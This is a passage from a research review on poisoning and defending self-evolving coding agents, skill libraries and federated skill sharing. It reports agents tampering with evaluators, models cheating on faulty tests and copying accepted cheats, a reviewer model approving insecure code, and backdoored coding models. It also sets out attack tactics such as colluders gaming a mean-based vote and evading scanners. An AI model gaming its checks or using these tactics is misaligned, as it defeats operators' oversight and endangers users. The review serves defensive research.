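People already upload malicious skills to public marketplaces, often in bulk. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills that two registries listed in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns, ran 4,287 candidates in a sandbox and manually reviewed those that misbehaved. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, about one in 630. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of them, using a template to imitate well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

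In a later collection, malicious skills were even more concentrated among a few accounts. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace. Two accounts had published 81% of these, and about a third of the skills belonged to a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The paper also cites the security company Antiy, which counted 1,184 malicious skills in one coordinated campaign on the same marketplace.

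The concentration in the ClawHub sample partly reflects how Guo and colleagues collected it. When they found a malicious skill, they looked for others from the same account, which favours prolific uploaders. The number of accounts also may not match the number of people, since one person can open several accounts and a group can share one. Both studies provide good evidence of organised mass uploading, but not of independent contributors dividing an attack among themselves.

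Most of these skills delivered conventional malware. In the ClawHub sample, 86.3% told the user or agent to install a supposedly necessary extra program, which was the malware. They were not designed to enter an agent's library through copying or shared experience. Only 12 of the 703 skills targeted the agent itself, for example by changing its goals. One was written to make the agent run an attacker's code at the start of every later session, and another included instructions to spread its message to other agents. Attackers have therefore attempted persistence and self-propagation outside the laboratory, but the study does not report whether either worked on real users' agents.

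Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* that skills can also be harmless individually but harmful in combination. In their tests, undoing the change to any one skill removed the harm.

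## Defences for evolutionary coding agents

The operator of an evolutionary coding agent can defend against poisoning at five points: before running outside material, while scoring programs, when a new skill enters the library, when the agent rewrites itself, and after contamination. The defences vary widely in strength. A short instruction stopped nearly all copying of malicious skills, whereas continued evolution on a general security benchmark left contaminated agents about as insecure as before. Many standard precautions guard against an agent that cheats on a good benchmark and do little when the benchmark itself is malicious.

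The experiments behind these defences had no coordinated attackers. Roesner and Kohno modelled a single attacker, as did *EVOMAL*. In the other studies, the agent or the search itself exploited the scoring.

### Checking and isolating outside material

A provenance check establishes where a benchmark or seed program came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. If a benchmark's publisher posts its hash, an operator can detect a doctored copy. A benchmark that was malicious from the start still passes this check, because its hash matches the published one.

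The same limit applies to seed programs. When Yang and colleagues start a TurboEvolve search from a pool, they group and rank the programs without regard to who wrote them. Recording each program's author and original run would not prove the program safe, but it would let the operator trace the program's descendants if somebody later found a problem.

Operators can also audit a benchmark's contents. Roesner and Kohno suggest running ordinary security scanners, or a language model, over benchmarks as well as evolved agents, but they did not test this on benchmarks. In their certificate benchmark, a scanner could find the reference solutions that skip the certificate check, but a human reader might accept them because test servers often use self-signed certificates.

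An operator could also run a trusted agent on a new benchmark and read the agent's failures before letting any agent learn from the benchmark. Poisoned tasks help the attacker only if a secure agent fails them, so several failures with the same certificate error would need an explanation. This check is also untested, and it would take a lot of reading on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

Running a program in a sandbox, a closed environment, limits the damage it can do while the system runs it. In the *EVOMAL* experiments, the malicious code ran in a sandbox and stole nothing of value. But the agents still copied it into new skills, because a sandbox does not affect what an agent reads and imitates. A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm from insecure habits that an agent picks up from a poisoned benchmark, because that harm occurs later, in the programs the agent writes for users.

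### Locking the evaluator

Some agents can edit the program that scores them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often this happens and how much overhead preventing it adds. The agents had to improve three machine-learning models, used for assessing credit risk, classifying small photographs and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the training code, the data and the evaluator.

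To lock the evaluator, the researchers scored each result with a clean copy kept outside the agent's folder. The agent could still edit its own copy, but this no longer affected the score. Separately, they blocked the training code from reading the test data. They tested every combination of the two defences with two ordinary agents, told only to improve the score, and with a scripted attacker that always tried to cheat in both ways.

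| Protection | Ordinary agents: runs with successful cheating | Scripted attacker: tampering with the evaluator | Scripted attacker: reading the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blocked test data | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents tampered with the evaluator in about half of their runs and never tried to read the test data. The rate was the same for both language models. Since there were two agents, one may have edited the evaluator in nearly every run and the other in hardly any.

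Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25% to 31% for the ordinary agents. Locking the evaluator and blocking the test data together added only about 2% for an agent that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that active agents trigger.

The language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, are small and old, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how often current agents would tamper. The benefit of the lock should carry over better to current agents, because it does not depend on the agent's behaviour. The block on test data is less secure because it works inside the training program and, as Atinafu and Cohen note, can miss files read by other programs that the agent starts.

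Locking the evaluator prevents the agent from changing it, but also preserves an evaluator that is already malicious. In this experiment, which had no evolutionary loop or outside attacker, some agents learned to skip certificate checks. They didn't need to tamper with anything, because insecure code received full marks.

A lock must also work in practice. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for a program that shrinks a language model's working memory while the model reads a long text. In the final tests, the programs were required to discard 88% of that memory and were scored on how well the model still answered questions. Two programs discarded nothing and scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full memory.

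Both programs lacked the step that selects what to keep, and the evaluator did not check the size of their output. Poudel and colleagues repaired the programs and made the evaluator reject any output of the wrong size. The programs' scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

In a later run, the search made the same change to code that the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve lets users put markers around the part of a program that may change, but its default prompt didn't tell the language model about them, and the software didn't reject edits outside them. The resulting program was useless, but it displaced a genuine one that had scored 90.7. Nobody had attacked the system, but the same gap would let a poisoned program alter code that the system's operator believed couldn't change.

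### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to enforce this boundary by checking that the code outside the editable block has not changed and keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. It also recommends rejecting programs that call certain system functions, running each program twice on the same input to see whether the output matches, and distrusting results that arrive within microseconds, since the program has probably stored the answer.

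The guidance also recommends fixed random seeds and held-out data. A fixed seed makes chance events the same in every run, so rerunning a program cannot raise its score by luck. The search can still favour programs that happen to suit those particular events. If 1,000 equally good programs had independent random errors in their scores, the top one would appear about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. Held-out data correct for this by testing the winner on cases that played no part in its selection.

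Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* divides evaluation into three tiers. The first tier checks whether a program is safe and permitted to run before it runs in full. These checks include a security review and a review of the outside services the program depends on. A program that fails gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores that program. The second tier tests whether the program is correct, and the third measures how well it performs.

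The tier matters for a security rule. For the second tier, Google recommends partial credit even for strict requirements, because a gradual penalty tells the search which programs are nearly correct. The score is then

$$F = \text{performance} - w \cdot \text{penalty}$$

and the search may learn to ignore a requirement if $w$ is too small, as Google itself warns. If skipping a certificate check raised performance by 20 points and cost a penalty of 5, insecure programs would win by 15. A rule that must never give way to performance therefore belongs in the first tier, where breaking it disqualifies the program.

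Google gives no measurements of how well its recommendations work. Most of them address gaming by the search itself. The security review and the check on outside services are the main ones that could catch deliberately planted code.

### Hidden answers and independent tests

Hiding the test cases prevents an agent from fitting its program to them, but the evaluator's feedback can leak them. For example, a candidate program could print the cases during evaluation for the agent to read afterwards. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) blocks this leak in a system where persistent agents write programs and run their own experiments. After a successful evaluation, the agent receives only the scores and other predefined measurements. After a failure, it receives the type and location of the error, sometimes with a short message from the evaluator. The system stores all other output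 where the agent cannot read it.

This could also make benchmark poisoning harder, because agents learned from error messages that they needed insecure code. The protection would be incomplete, since the error type alone may reveal a certificate problem. Honest agents would also lose useful information. Peng and colleagues did not test their restrictions against an attacker, and they acknowledge that their system relies on access rules without an operating-system sandbox.

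Held-out tests help against a poisoned benchmark only if someone other than the benchmark's author wrote them and insecure code fails them. For the certificate flaw, a useful test would present a false certificate and require the program to refuse the connection. Roesner and Kohno suggest combining any untrusted benchmark with an internal benchmark that rewards such behaviour. The operator would have to decide in advance which kinds of security to test.

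### Screening skills at admission

Operators can screen outsiders' skills before adding them to the library. *EVOMAL* tested four kinds of detector on its eight planted malicious skills and on the 275 infected copies that six language models made from them. It also measured false alarms on the library's 232 harmless skills and on clean skills that the agents wrote.

| Detector | Planted skills flagged | Harmless library skills flagged | Infected copies flagged | Clean new skills flagged |
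|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of malicious names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner (Bandit) | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard 3) | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt-injection classifier (Prompt Guard) | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The name list could not catch the renamed copies, but its failure on the planted skills is odd, since their names were reportedly on the list. The injection classifier caught all the planted skills but also flagged about 109 of the 232 harmless ones, so somebody would have to review almost half the library by hand.

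The code scanner has the best results in the table, but it was detecting one common way of sending data over a network. After the researchers changed that one line of code, the scanner caught only 25% of the planted skills and 7% of the copies, and the attack worked about as well as before. The scanner would still catch careless attackers, but it would also flag a fifth of the agents' clean work.

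Even a better filter on submissions would have a limited effect, because it would only make the agent less likely to see a planted skill. *EVOMAL* proves that once a planted skill gets through, the agent is exactly as likely to copy it as it would be with no filter.

Screening the agent's own skills before saving them can come too late. A filter for the known malicious pattern kept every infected skill out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks the malicious code had already run, because the agent executes a new skill before saving it. Renaming one function defeated the filter. Another screen dropped skills that matched a task suspiciously well. It removed no planted skills, because they matched the tasks no better than harmless ones.

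### An instruction against copying

The most effective defence in *EVOMAL* is a few lines of text in the agent's standing instructions, which the researchers call a counter-prompt. It warns the agent that code in retrieved skills may be described as mandatory and that this may be a sign of tampering, and it tells the agent to write only the code its task requires.

Without the counter-prompt, the six models' self-poisoning rates ranged from 20.3% to 41.8%. With it, the rates were at most 1.8% on two sets of programming tasks, and no malicious code ran. The highest rate in any test with the counter-prompt was 6.7% (one infected skill in 15 tasks), for a model facing planted skills tailored to those tasks. The counter-prompt also remained effective over five rounds of library renewal and in two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

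The wording of the counter-prompt mattered little as long as it kept the instruction not to copy. A shortened version and a paraphrase both kept DeepSeek's rate below 1%. General advice to be careful left it at 30% or more, compared with 41.8% without any warning. The researchers also rewrote the planted skills in six ways to get around the counter-prompt, for instance by changing every name it mentioned or by making the malicious code look necessary for the task. The rate did not exceed 1.3% for any of these versions.

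The measured side effects were small. The agents copied harmless helpers less often (for DeepSeek, in 2.0% of tasks, down from 13.7%), and some of that copying may have been useful. No model completed significantly fewer tasks. However, a task counted as complete if the agent submitted any answer within 15 steps, so the experiments cannot rule out a drop in answer quality.

The researchers did not test an attacker who knows the counter-prompt's full text and systematically optimises a skill against it. This threat is realistic because they have published the text. The agents also come without a counter-prompt, so operators have to add it themselves.

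### Signed quarantine

A second proposal in *EVOMAL* allows agents to write infected skills but prevents them from finding those skills again. It divides the library into a searchable part and an unsearchable quarantine area. A trusted curator signs every skill in the searchable part with a cryptographic key that the agent does not have. Skills that the agent writes go into quarantine.

The formula for the growth of an infection is $\rho = c\,q\,\phi$. The counter-prompt reduces $c$, the chance that the agent copies a skill it sees. Quarantine reduces $q$, the number of tasks for which a search returns an infected skill, to almost zero for the agent's own copies. With quarantine, the infection cannot sustain itself, whatever language model the agent uses and however the attacker writes the planted skill.

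*EVOMAL* supports this with a proof but reports no experiment. The proof assumes that the agent cannot forge a signature or persuade the curator to sign its skills, that nothing leaves quarantine, and that the text of quarantined skills does not reach the model by another route, such as an error log or a summary of earlier work. Quarantine does not prevent the first infection. If the curator signs a planted skill by mistake, agents can keep copying it, and each copy can run once in the task that produced it.

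Quarantine severely limits an agent meant to build on its own work, because the agent cannot reuse anything it has learned until somebody approves it. A curator could review quarantined skills and release the good ones, but the guarantee would depend on the curator's accuracy. If the curator wrongly releases a share $m$ of infected skills, each infected skill produces $m\rho$ new ones per round instead of $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.5$, as in the earlier example, the infection dies out if the curator stops more than a third of the infected skills. A moderately accurate curator could therefore contain an outbreak, although each infected skill released could still do harm.

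### Controlling what the agent changes

The original Darwin Gödel Machine prompt advised against benchmark-specific changes, and this advice seems to have blocked the poisoned benchmark in early trials. For their main experiments, Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt, for instance by encouraging tools that produce reusable code. They did not test the advice by itself, so it is unclear how much protection it provided.

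Such advice could rule out some useful specialised tools. Roesner and Kohno expect little conflict between security and performance, because an agent that makes general improvements should also do better on new tasks. They also recommend adding explicit security guidance, which none of the three systems had.

Reviewing each change is more direct, but SICA's review committee had no instructions about security and approved the insecure change. Roesner and Kohno therefore added a fourth reviewer, running on Qwen3.5-397B, and instructed it to veto any proposal that raised security concerns.

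In the first generation, the new reviewer noted that skipping certificate checks appeared to weaken security but approved the change anyway, on the grounds that it applied only to test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. The resulting agent wrote insecure code for half of the ordinary tasks. In the next generation, the reviewer blocked the proposed change on the grounds that it traded security for a better score. It required the agent to keep a rule to try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one.

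All answers to the ordinary tasks were then secure. The rule is still weak, because someone who intercepted the connection with a false certificate would trigger the fallback. The experiment covered one system and one language model, so it cannot show how often a security reviewer would give in to pressure to improve the score. Roesner and Kohno suggest an automatic veto that does not depend on benchmark results. They also cite experiments in which even limited supervision by simulated humans reduced the loss of safety in self-evolving agents.

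### Recovering after contamination

Roesner and Kohno tested whether better benchmarks would remove an insecure habit that an agent had already learned. They took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve for roughly four to ten more generations. They ran four versions of the experiment, each with a different benchmark.

The first was the poisoned benchmark again, for comparison, and the second was its clean counterpart. The third was CWEval, a published benchmark that tests whether code is both correct and secure, to which they added a task on certificate checks. The fourth, which they designed to undo this contamination, resembled the poisoned benchmark but penalised code that skipped the certificate check. The table gives the number of insecure answers out of 30 on ordinary tasks.

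| System | Poisoned benchmark | Clean benchmark | CWEval with a certificate task | Benchmark against this poison | What became of the insecure tool or instruction under the last benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | 29 | 28 | 27 | 8 | It remained beside a new, secure tool |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | The agent limited it to tasks that mention self-signed certificates |
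| Hyperagents | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0 | The agent deleted it |

The clean benchmark had no effect, as the researchers expected. CWEval also failed, which is more surprising because the added task penalised insecure code. But that task never mentioned HTTPS, and the web address appeared only when the program ran. Without those cues, the agent often wrote secure code and passed, so the benchmark put little pressure on it to change. The agent still wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks that showed an HTTPS address.

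The last benchmark worked because its designers knew the poison and its triggers. An operator who suspects contamination but does not know its form lacks that advantage. Even with that advantage, only Hyperagents removed the instruction completely, and the instruction remaining in SICA could still affect future work. Each number comes from a single run, so the differences between the systems may partly reflect chance.

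If the operator knows what the poison is, it is simpler to delete the insecure tool or instruction by hand, or to restore a version of the agent from before its exposure to the poisoned benchmark. Restoring an old version also discards the useful improvements made since then and requires a record of which benchmark shaped each version.

Asking for security in the task did not reliably help against the certificate habit, but it worked better against the habit of ignoring token signatures. Agents with that habit wrote secure code whenever the function's name referred to authentication or verification.

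Skill libraries need a thorough clean-up for a different reason. An infection can keep spreading after the operator removes the planted skills. If a library contained 64 infected copies and a scanner found 85% of them, about ten would remain. If each of those produced 1.5 new ones per round, and the new ones did the same, the library would have more than 64 again within five rounds. The operator would also have to stop the copying, for example with the counter-prompt.

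The following table lists the defences in the order in which an operator can use them.

| Defence | Entry point it protects | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and records of origin | Benchmarks and seed programs | No experiment | Material that was malicious from the start |
| Isolated execution | Any code the system runs | Malicious code in the *EVOMAL* sandbox reached no real keys | Agents still copy malicious code and learn insecure habits |
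| Locked evaluator | The evaluator, against changes by the agent | Successful tampering fell from about 50% of runs to 0%, with 25–31% more running time | An evaluator that is already malicious; leaks of test data |
| Hidden answers, fixed seeds and held-out tests | Benchmarks | Google recommends them for AlphaEvolve; no experiment with a poisoner | Tests by the same malicious author, or tests that insecure code can pass |
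| Name lists, code scanners and classifiers | Skills | They flagged 0–85% of infected copies | Small changes to the code; many false alarms |
| Counter-prompt | Skills the agent reads | Self-poisoning fell from 20.3–41.8% to at most 6.7% across all tests | An attacker who optimises against the published text; possible loss of quality |
| Signed quarantine | Skills the agent writes | A proof, with no experiment | The first infection; mistakes by the curator; little reuse of the agent's own work |
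| Advice against benchmark-specific changes | Benchmarks | The original Darwin Gödel Machine proposed no insecure tools in early trials | No test of the advice by itself |
| Security reviewer | Benchmarks | In one experiment, it first approved the insecure change and later blocked it | Pressure from the benchmark score |
| Continued evolution on a better benchmark | The contaminated agent | Insecure answers fell to 8 of 30 in one system and 0 of 30 in two | The operator must already know the poison; only one system removed it fully |

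## When many parties evolve one shared skill library

Several parties can combine federated training with self-improving agents by jointly evolving written skills. Each client's agent learns from its own private work and sends edits to a server, where a language model merges them. As in federated training, a malicious client can send a poisoned edit. Any accepted edit then stays in the shared library until something removes it, as it would in a self-improving agent.

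Two systems of this kind appeared in 2026, *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) in June and *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) in October. Neither paper tested a malicious client, so the attacks described below are inferred from the systems' published rules, not from experimental results.

### Separate libraries in FederatedSkill

FederatedSkill keeps users' session records private, whereas *SkillClaw* (2026) pools them. After each task, the client's language model writes a patch that adds, edits or deletes skill files. The client uploads the patch with a short summary and the task reward. An agent on the server compares the patches and updates a separate library for each client, because a skill that suits one language model can confuse another.

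The experiments used three honest clients and 20 families of tasks, such as production planning and data repair. When all three clients used the same model, GLM-5, their average success rate was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% for clients that evolved their skills on their own. When each client used a different model, the average gain was about six percentage points.

Yang and colleagues assume that every client is trustworthy and leave poisoned patches to future work. Their server relies heavily on rewards that clients report themselves, so a malicious client could attach a perfect score to any patch. The server's merging agent has instructions to apply a fully successful patch whole, but it prefers a client's own successful patch to another client's. A poisoned patch would therefore spread most easily to clients that had just failed the task.

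An honest mistake has already spread this way. One client wrote a table of field names for comparing records, and the server copied it to a client that used the model Kimi K2.5. The table had no entry for data-centre hardware, so Kimi's agent used generic names instead and failed a hardware task. The third client, which never received the table, solved the task. Kimi's agent solved six of the eight tasks in that family, compared with seven when it evolved alone.

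### One round of FedSkillGit

FedSkillGit maintains one skill document for all clients. A separate experience document records the failures that clients have seen and the edits that did not help. In the main experiments, a round worked as follows:

1. The server sends the current skill to three of the ten clients. Each client's agent works through its own training tasks, and a language model proposes a patch, which is a limited number of edits that add or replace rules. It also summarises the failures that led to them.
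2. The client filters the patch and the summary for private information. A language model replaces names, file paths and similar details with placeholders, and an auditor compares the result with a fixed list of private values. If any value remains, the client filters the text again.
3. A language model on the server updates the experience document and merges the patches into a candidate skill. Its instructions allow it to drop an edit only if the edit repeats another or has an invalid structure.
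4. All ten clients try the candidate on their own validation tasks and report their success rates.
5. The server publishes the candidate if its combined score is no lower than the recorded score of the current version. Otherwise, the current version stays. Two rejections in a row end the process.

Lan and colleagues tested this with three language models on general questions, mathematics problems and questions about documents. On average, success was 4.3 points higher than when each client evolved the skill alone, and it was usually within about a point of what a system that pooled the clients' data achieved.

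The privacy filter does not protect against poisoning. It runs on the client, so a malicious client can skip it, and it checks for leaked details, not harmful advice. The merging model is not instructed to look for harm either, so the clients' scores are the only check on a harmful edit.

### How colluders could win the vote

The paper gives no formula for weighting the clients' reports. It describes the score as measured on the union of their validation sets, which suggests that each client counts in proportion to its number of validation tasks. If the sets are equally large, the server publishes when

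$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i^{\text{new}} - s_i^{\text{old}}\big) \ge 0$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate that client $i$ reports and $N$ is the number of clients.

Suppose a candidate lowers success by 5 points for eight honest clients, and two colluders each report a rise of 30. The mean change is (8 × −5 + 2 × 30) / 10 = +2, so the server publishes the candidate. The median change is −5, so a server using the median instead would reject it. The table compares the two rules in this and three other cases with ten clients.

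| Reported changes in success | Mean | Median | Decision by mean | Decision by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight honest clients −5, two colluders +30 | +2 | −5 | Publish | Reject |
| Eight honest clients +5, two colluders −30 | −2 | +5 | Reject | Publish |
| Six honest clients +1, four honest clients −30 | −11.4 | +1 | Reject | Publish |
| No change for any client | 0 | 0 | Publish | Publish |

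The second case is sabotage, which would end the process if the colluders did it in two successive rounds. The third case shows a possible drawback of the median when clients do different work, since a slight benefit to a majority would outweigh serious harm to the rest.

A false report can inflate a success rate only up to 100%. If the colluders' recorded rate is 79%, about the level FedSkillGit reached on general questions with one model, each can report a rise of at most 21 points. Two colluders could then hide an average fall of about 5 points among the other eight clients, while a lone attacker could hide only 2.3 points among the other nine. On the mathematics problems, where the same model scored 29%, two colluders could hide a fall of almost 18 points. Colluders could also report a larger rise by understating their scores for the first version.

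The attack in the last row of the table is the most worrying because it requires no lies. A planted rule that matters only in rare situations would leave every validation score unchanged, and the server would publish it under either acceptance rule. *FedSkillGit* says in its abstract that scores must improve, but its formula also accepts a tie. Requiring an improvement would help only a little, because the planted rule could be in the same candidate as another party's useful edit.

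A malicious client could use the experience document to get around the vote. The server updates the document before the clients score the candidate, and the paper describes no step that undoes the update after a rejection. Clients' models are also instructed not to propose rules that the document lists as rejected. A malicious client could falsely report that a safety rule had failed, which might stop honest clients from proposing it.

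### Why numerical filters do not fit text

Robust aggregation relies on numerical operations that have no direct equivalent for sentences. For example, "back up every file" and "never make backups" have no useful midpoint. FedSkillGit's merging instructions forbid averaging edits, so averaging cannot dilute an edit the way it dilutes a client's update in FedAvg.

Distances are easier to calculate, because software can turn sentences into lists of numbers that roughly reflect their meaning, but they are a poor guide to harm. A harmful edit can be nearly identical to a harmless one, as "delete files afterwards" is to "delete temporary files afterwards", and two honest clients with different tasks may send edits that have nothing in common. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes the same problem with messages between cooperating language models.

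The nearest substitute is to accept a rule only if several clients propose it. FedSkillGit instead discards repeated edits, so one proposal has the same effect as three. A single attacker is enough to get an edit into the candidate, and accomplices mainly add votes. With two colluders among ten clients, at least one could propose edits in 53% of rounds, and both could vote in every round. In SkillClaw, by contrast, poisoning usually failed with one false session record and usually succeeded with three. Requiring support from several clients would stop a lone attacker, but it would also discard honest lessons that only one client had learned.

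Colluders could also split a harmful change across several edits. Zhu and colleagues studied skills that are harmful only in combination, but assumed that one attacker controls all of them and can package them as a suite under a single brand. In a shared library, different clients could supply the parts, and a reviewer who read each edit separately might see nothing wrong. Because the merging model reads the edits, a client could also include text meant to influence it, which would not work against an averaging formula.

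### Tracing and undoing edits

With text, an operator can see who proposed a rule and delete only that rule, which is a large advantage over numerical updates. FedSkillGit's merging model records what it did with every submitted edit, and FederatedSkill logs the source, reward and reason for each change. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that changes to text are reversible, while nobody can precisely roll back a change to a model's weights. *SkillWiki* (2026) keeps a reviewable history for each skill across a whole repository.

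Rollback works only if somebody finds the problem. FedSkillGit rejects a new version when its score falls, so this check misses a planted rule that doesn't lower the score. Its clients can also propose replacing a rule's text but not deleting the rule. In FederatedSkill, the server may rewrite one client's skill to suit another, so the harmful part could survive in different words after an operator deletes the original. The infected copies in *EVOMAL* outlasted the planted skills for the same reason. An authorship record may also name only one of several accounts that belong to the same person.

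Tracing edits means giving up some privacy. FedSkillGit's server can read each client's filtered edits, and secure aggregation would hide the text that the merging model needs. In an audit of FederatedSkill, patches revealed about 5% of the sensitive details in the clients' session records, compared with 52% for plain summaries of the same records. Most skill authors are not yet close to facing this choice, since *How Agent Skills Evolve* found that recovery and security were still underdeveloped in skills on GitHub.

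### A backdoored model that rewrites programs

A backdoor planted during federated training could also affect an evolutionary system. Suppose several companies jointly tune a coding model, and colluding clients plant a backdoor in it. Somebody then uses the model to rewrite programs in a system such as OpenEvolve. When the trigger appears in the prompt, the model adds a harmful line to the child program, and later programs can inherit it. Replacing the model would then not be enough, because the stored programs would still contain the harmful line.

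Attackers could divide this work between the two systems. One group would poison the model, and an accomplice would supply a seed program that contains the trigger.

Nobody appears to have tested this chain. In Roesner and Kohno's work, the attacker controlled only the benchmark. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) lists attacks on agents' models and attacks on self-evolution as separate lines of research. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) warns, without experimental evidence, that AlphaEvolve's repeated edits could reinforce malicious code.

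*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It models one attacker who publishes a backdoored coding model, with no federated training or evolutionary search. The models, versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, issued a harmful command when the trigger appeared in material that the agent read. On unfamiliar software projects, the attack worked 84% to 95% of the time with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and 33% to 63% of the time with one for every four. Malicious clients in a federated group could hardly supply such proportions unless several colluded.

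Further training on ordinary coding tasks did not remove the backdoor. Its success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. The smaller model then scored 40.9% on a set of real software problems, against 42.9% for the clean version, and beat the clean version on a second benchmark. A developer who chose models by benchmark score might well pick the backdoored version. The larger backdoored model was easier to tell from its clean version, scoring 47.3% against 54.3% on the software problems.

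Using several models would not necessarily reduce the risk from a poisoned one. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that chooses a model from a group for each edit. If one of four equally likely models had a backdoor, there would be a 99.7% chance that it made at least one of the 20 successive edits leading to a program. The backdoor's trigger would still have to be present during such an edit, and a clean model might later remove the harmful line. ShinkaEvolve also checks that code outside the editable blocks stays the same, which limits where such a line could go.

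### Cheating that spreads between agents

A shared record can spread bad behaviour even if nobody intends harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

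Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against their spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. FedSkillGit could have a similar problem. Its experience document keeps rejected edits so that clients will not repeat them, but agents may copy ideas from those edits even though they are marked as rejected. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

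To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, so the attack involved no coordination, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

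This differs from planted poison in several ways. The cheat was in plain view and had no trigger. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but 33% of agents in new teams cheated without one, before the record contained anything. The models' weights never changed, and the habit mostly faded once agents could no longer see the example. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

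A skill library could make such a habit last by storing the cheat as a reusable skill, but the experiments did not include a library. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.
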